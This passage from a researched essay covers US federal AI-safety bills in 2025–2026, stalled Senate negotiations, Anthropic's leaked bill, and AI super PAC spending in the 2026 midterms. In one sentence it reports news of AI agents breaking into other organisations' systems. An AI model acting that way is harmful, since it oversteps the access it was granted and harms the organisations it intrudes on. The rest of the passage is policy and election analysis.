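Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension before the law took effect (FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*). If so, the lawsuit had an effect without a court ruling, and other states may have noticed. But its argument would be of little use against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which have nothing to do with race or sex. The federal government could claim instead that those laws burden trade between states. That claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept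 in very small pens, even though nearly all of those pigs were raised in other states.

So far the order has had little effect on the frontier safety laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline of the federal law it wanted. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, replied that the outline "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026)).

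### The federal bills

Members of Congress have written many bills with more substance. The table lists six of the main ones, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make the Energy Department test the most powerful models; fines of at least $1 million a day |
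| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require public safety frameworks, independent audits and transparency reports; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July 2026) | Warner (Democrat) | Make developers give the National Security Agency their model weights 21 days before release; fines of at least $100,000 a day |
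| AI Emergency Button Act (September 2026) | Kennedy (Republican) | Require an off switch, controlled by the company, on every advanced model sold in the country |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (September 2026) | Warner (Democrat) | Create a safety board that sets binding standards and gets access to models 45 days before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI |

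The FRONTIER Act is the one most clearly designed as a trade, in which states would give up their laws on AI development and large developers would face federal duties in return. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first published a much longer draft in June, which industry, civil society and labour groups opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July they introduced one part of it as a separate bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

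The three-year limit is a sensible response to the fear that preemption will last longer than is justified. If the federal rule proved weak, states could legislate again around 2030. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that some safety advocates and Democrats still dislike the bill because it preempts state laws. The limit would also give companies only three years of certainty.

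Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models that do well, or that someone could modify to do well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security", the economy or public health. This definition addresses Gavin Newsom's objection when he vetoed SB 1047, that a small specialised model can be as dangerous as a huge one. The drawback is that a developer can't tell from how much it spent on computing whether the law applies. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would also have given developers' most valuable secrets to a spy agency. Warner's September bill gave the agency's role to a board in the Commerce Department.

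Other proposals were narrower. A House Republican introduced a bill in June 2026 to make developers report serious incidents (PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026)). MeriTalk reports that Blackburn proposed a duty of care for chatbot developers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also proposed an off switch and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

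### How the autumn talks stalled

In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. News of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems had already alarmed Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and they might introduce it within a week.

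The group was promising because Thune decides what the Senate votes on, Cruz runs the committee responsible, and Klobuchar could bring Democratic support. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a narrower scope than that of most bills in the table.

But senators already disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns on 9 September, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz considered a single national standard essential. On 29 September he and Klobuchar said that their committee would not take up a bill before the November election, and Cruz said he was "frustrated by that"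 (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The senators never published their draft, so outsiders can't tell exactly which clause they couldn't agree on. Their public positions suggest it was either preempting state laws or the strength of the federal rules. These are hard to separate, because the more state laws already require, the stronger a federal rule has to be before Democrats will accept it in their place.

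In September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had gone to Cruz's committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no action since. A committee chair can stop a bill without objecting to it or explaining anything, by leaving it off the agenda.

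### One senator's objection

Two senators tried to avoid the committees by asking for unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately, and it passes unless somebody objects. The Senate routinely uses it for uncontroversial bills, which saves days of debate. A senator who tries it with a disputed bill usually expects to fail, but wants to make an opponent object on the Senate floor and explain why.

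John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went first on 16 September with his bill requiring an AI off switch. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said such a broad rule could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy turned this down because another study would mean more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

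According to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul added the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. He was right that such a rule must carefully define which models it covers, and senators usually work that out in hearings. His example is less convincing, because a hospital would also want to be able to turn off software that started recommending the wrong drugs.

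On 29 September, Warner put forward a bill that he called "as pared down as possible". It would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline was longer than California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. However, the bill would also have let a board examine a model for 45 days before its release, which neither state allows its officials to do.

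According to Roll Call, Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also said that Congress shouldn't legislate on AI hastily or "in a closed manner", and he described AI as a race with China.

Some of this criticism was reasonable. Warner's bill was so new that it had no number, and a board that writes binding standards for a whole industry has a lot of power. The complaint about haste is harder to accept from Cruz. He chaired the committee that could have examined such a bill without rushing, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been there for exactly a year, and his own draft was still secret.

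The next day Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes of themselves (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)).

Senators use these objections on many subjects. In April 2026 Paul was holding up Cruz's bill on household appliances, nicknamed "Spy Fridge", and Cruz was holding up Paul's bill on a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky. Cruz complained that 99 senators supported his bill and only Paul opposed it, according to the debate on congress.wiki (2026). The Senate never voted on Kennedy's bill or Warner's, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported either.

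### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have let outside evaluators check developers without a licence, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

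A judge might well find that a grave risk isn't "imminent" if nobody can say when the harm will happen. For example, evaluators might find that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus if somebody got past its filters, but not know whether that will happen next week or in five years. The government would also have to make its case largely with evidence that the company holds. The lack of a licence for evaluators is another weakness, because they would have less reason to be strict than the certifiers in Dean Ball's scheme, who could lose theirs.

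Anthropic can reply that a power to block a product should be hard to use, and that no federal AI law now gives the government that power. Its bill might also have had a better chance than Warner's in a Republican Senate, since Cruz had asked for a role for judges and an end to the patchwork of state laws. But the bill's limits probably also reflect Anthropic's own views. It had asked for similar limits on SB 1047 in 2024, when Democrats controlled California's legislature and it did not need to win Republican votes.

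Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, when Amodei called it too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard. Preempting state laws while setting a federal rule is consistent with that position. After the leak, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Outsiders rarely see what a company asks for in private. Anthropic's request was milder than its public warnings would suggest, but the company still asked for binding rules. The request doesn't look much like an attempt to shut out competitors, since unlicensed evaluators and a high threshold for blocking models would help every developer.

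### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further than anyone else. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill covers precursor traits because a ban that began only when somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late. Its biggest problem is that some of these traits may already be present in models that millions of people use. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Anthropic had similar trouble defining its threshold for automated research.

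Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejects any moratorium, arguing that America would lose its edge over China. But the bill's basic idea overlaps with some thinking in the industry, since Altman and Brockman have also put human control ahead of building superintelligence.

In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban, according to *Newsweek*.

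### Lobbying, the president and the Senate's rules

Companies' lobbying does not seem to have decided these fights. The moratorium failed even though large technology companies and investors wanted it, the White House supported it and Republicans controlled both chambers. The leading developers also failed to get a federal safety law in 2026, when several of their chief executives were asking for one. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", Gold reported in September. Some companies may have asked for a law because they knew they wouldn't get one, but Lehane at least asked Congress to act before it adjourned.

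Lobbying explains more about what the bills say. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Cruz–Klobuchar draft while the public couldn't read it. Preemption proposals have kept returning since 2025 despite two defeats, surely in part because the companies want them. Investors and chipmakers who prefer no federal safety law also have an easier task than companies that want one, because Congress was unlikely to pass one anyway.

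There is no public evidence that a company asked Paul or Cruz to object. Paul would be an odd choice for a company to ask, because in 2025 he opposed the moratorium that the industry wanted. His dislike of federal power explains both that position and his opposition to a federal requirement in 2026.

Trump's opposition explains much of Congress's inaction. He called the danger a "hoax" in September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats, so even a safety bill supported by all 47 other senators would need 13 Republicans to end debate and 20 to override a veto. A few Republicans, such as Hawley and Kennedy, have disagreed with Trump about AI, but Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" for action among the rest. Johnson said that the companies could "self-police". Some House Democrats asked him to delay the autumn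 recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but the recess went ahead.

The parties would still disagree over preemption under a friendlier president. Most of the Republicans who would accept a federal rule want it to replace the state laws, and many Democrats will accept that only if the rule is strong. Two members agreed on terms in the FRONTIER Act, but neither party's leaders have adopted them.

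The Senate's rules favour those who want to block legislation, which makes each of these disagreements more damaging. The rules have protected states from preemption as well as companies from federal regulation. Because preemption would have needed 60 votes as a separate bill, its supporters had to put it in a budget bill and then consider the defence bill, where reluctant Republicans could insist on its removal.

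Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Brian Schatz had hoped that the Senate would turn to AI in the weeks after the election, and Cruz had said that his committee might consider a bill then. By early December the administration had given a list of deadlines to the six companies that signed the White House accord, but Congress still hadn't set any.

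## AI money in the 2026 US elections

The AI industry spent heavily on the elections of many members of the next Congress, who will decide whether to revive the federal bills. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $79 million from AI-focused super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

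Most of this money came from groups that want stricter rules for AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a slightly lower total, attributes $44.4 million to these groups and $27.9 million to groups that want lighter regulation.

### A strategy from the cryptocurrency industry

The cryptocurrency industry developed the strategy in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake. The PAC raised a huge fund and used much of it to punish a few critics. It also spent smaller sums supporting allies in both parties, most of whom were going to win anyway. Other lawmakers could see that the industry would support its allies and spend against its critics.

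Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Crypto super PACs spent $40 million on his race, he lost, and Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake. But in July 2025 Congress passed the Genius Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, so the strategy looked like a success.

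Threatening lawmakers can cost a group much less than campaigning in each of their races. If it spends $40 million to defeat one senator, and 20 other senators then avoid upsetting it, it has spent $2 million for each of the 20, and it may not have to spend again at the next election. The threat works only if the target loses and other lawmakers believe the money was the reason.

AI investors started their own version of the crypto campaign in August 2025. It used tactics and staff from that campaign and had close ties to the same Republican consulting firm, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

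### Leading the Future and Public First

The investors' network, Leading the Future, and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations by April 2026, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

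Public First formed a few months later to oppose it, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Public First wants stronger safeguards and also has a super PAC for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million.

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. The company stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC between April and June. The nonprofit has other donors, so that money need not have come from Anthropic. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, however, the nonprofit can spend more of the other donors' money on elections. It doesn't publish a list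 of donors, so outsiders can't tell who paid for the ads.

The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some rules, such as protections for children online, and they mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Even on that question, Carson says he could accept overriding state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law. Each network's position also suits its best-known backers. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

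The federal totals leave out a lot of spending on state politics. Jenkins cites a report that super PACs with money from Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates who favour the industry. That is nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

### Alex Bores and the 12th district

The two networks fought their biggest battle in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who represents it. Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025, and the next month Leading the Future promised to stop him. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

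Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after the governor weakened it, but still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

Public First spent even more to help Bores. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counts other groups that supported Bores, such as one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and gets a higher total. By that count, AI groups spent about $19 million for him and $8 million against him.

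Bores came a close second among five candidates on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won with 39% of the vote.

The attack is not the only plausible explanation for the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he once worked for, gave $10 million to help him. The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored California's SB 53, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). That isn't conclusive, since many candidates poll badly before voters have heard of them, and $19 million of friendly advertising would raise most candidates' poll numbers.

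Leading the Future also gained little on policy from Bores's defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores does not. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

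A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way (*Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin.

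Other politicians could draw two lessons from the race. One is that a lawmaker who leads on AI safety will attract wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents. The other, which is more useful to the industry, is that a cautious politician might do better to vote for AI rules but let somebody else write them. Lasher supported the same bill as Bores but had not led the fight for it, and AI groups spent little or nothing against him.

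### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much less active. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres.

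On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The table covers competitive races in which at least one of the two networks had spent money, some of it in the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
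|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican | None reported | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for the Republican | None reported | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican | None reported | Democrat |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for the Democrat | $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | None reported | $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
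| Alabama, 2nd district | None reported | $960,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for the Republican | Republican |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, regardless of which network supported them. In Nebraska, where they had no candidate, the Republican beat an independent. A candidate's party therefore predicted these results better than support from either network did.

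South Carolina offers the best evidence that AI money hurt the candidate it backed. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and made an issue of who was paying for Graham's advertisements. Andrews won by more than four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. But Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent very little.

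AI money did less badly in the election than a widely reported figure suggests. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the morning after the election that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money. More than $64 million went into one race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again and this time won. The AI money in the nine lost races came to roughly $7 million, some of it from Public First. Over the whole election, crypto groups spent $170.5 million, more than twice as much as AI groups.

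### Why a high win rate proves little

Super PACs like to publish their win rates, but a group can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who don't need its help. CNBC reports that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two of the others hadn't yet faced voters. Public First had won every race except the one in Manhattan.

Fairshake provides the clearest example, because White (2026) separated its safe races from its competitive ones. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* shows that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. White counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party, or, for a primary, if the polls are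 close.

Fairshake spent $154.5 million and did about as well as someone who backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to pick a side in each of the 18 competitive races. On average, the coin tosses would have picked nine winners, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%.

Money spent on safe seats may still buy influence. A senator who was certain to win still knows who helped, and may be more willing to meet with them. A group that wants allies on an important committee may gain more from a grateful chairman than from a newcomer. The evidence of that influence would be in what the chairman does after the election, which the win rate doesn't measure.

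### Whose victory?

Industry groups argued before the election that people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were trying to take credit for wins that had other causes (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Afterwards, technology insiders denied that the results were a rejection of their industry, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports.

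The industry is mostly right about the congressional races. Public First itself supported losing Republicans in Florida and Alabama, and a national swing towards Democrats explains most of the results in the table. Two other pro-regulation groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, have a better record. According to Gage, all 11 candidates they opposed lost. But a win rate is no better as evidence when safety groups use it. One of the 11 was the Republican in North Carolina, in a year when Republicans were losing nearly everywhere.

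Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. Their caution is more persuasive because the Center wants stricter rules and had good reason to claim a victory.

Local votes give the critics stronger evidence, because voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures that dealt directly with data centres. Winning candidates seem to have noticed this opposition. Brown said in his victory speech, "I do not work for data centers." *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes this line and others like it. Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

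### What the public wants

Polls show that most Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on 8 October 2026. In its poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

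Neither question was about a law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not trust the government to slow it down, and the polls on SB 1047 showed that support for a particular bill depends heavily on the wording. Still, these numbers give a politician little evidence that the public wants lighter rules.

But people who want AI rules usually care more about other issues. Hashim and colleagues cite a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important for their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. Rogelberg reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's.

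This is compatible with an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, because voters could call several issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more of them chose corruption, the cost of living and other matters. Among 1,000 voters, 560 could easily consider AI a major issue while fewer than five put it first. A politician who disappoints the 560 on AI can keep most of their votes by pleasing them on prices.

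People who oppose data centres also don't necessarily support safety testing. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. A member of Congress could respond to those voters with a bill on electricity prices, without regulating frontier models.

The advertisements make it even harder for voters to judge candidates on AI. Jenkins reports that by August a watchdog group had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, most of which did not discuss AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly promised that their candidates would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). The groups presumably chose subjects that win votes. Voters learn nothing from such advertisements about a candidate's position on AI, although the candidate knows who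 paid for them and why.

So Congress hears donors' views on AI regulation separately, but hears the public's views mixed with its opinions on everything else. This resembles the imbalance Mancur Olson described, except that in 2026 some rich donors supported stricter rules.

### How to tell whether the threat worked

The strategy is meant to change what lawmakers do, and election results are only indirect evidence of whether it does. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Nobody has yet shown that the signal changed a vote in Congress on AI, and there have been hardly any such votes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws about a month before Leading the Future began, and it has not voted on a safety bill for frontier models since.

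Congress has voted on more of the crypto industry's bills, with mixed results. The industry got the Genius Act in 2025, but *Issue 110* (White, 2026) reports that its next big bill, the Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. That happened a few weeks before the election, when fear of Fairshake should have been near its height.

Retiring members of Congress could provide a better test, because a super PAC can't threaten their re-election. Suppose 60% of retiring members and 60% of those running again support an AI safety bill. A super PAC then ends the career of one of the bill's authors, and support falls to 58% among the retiring members but to 45% among the others. Something other than fear might explain the two-point drop common to both groups, but the extra 13-point drop among those running again would be fairly good evidence that the threat had worked. Only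 a few dozen members retire in a typical year, so the difference would have to be large to stand out from chance.

Brown's return to the Senate offers another way to test whether fear of Fairshake led senators to support the crypto industry. If it did, some who supported the industry before November should now feel free to oppose it. Researchers would need to compare the votes of only those senators who served both before and after the election, because the new Democratic majority will change the vote totals anyway.

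Voting records still wouldn't show the whole effect, because a threat can also stop a lawmaker from sponsoring or writing a bill. Lists of sponsors would help, especially if lawmakers withdrew their names soon after a super PAC announced a target. Some politicians weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House and attacked AI super PACs during his campaign. He won the Republican primary for a state senate seat on the same day that Bores lost.
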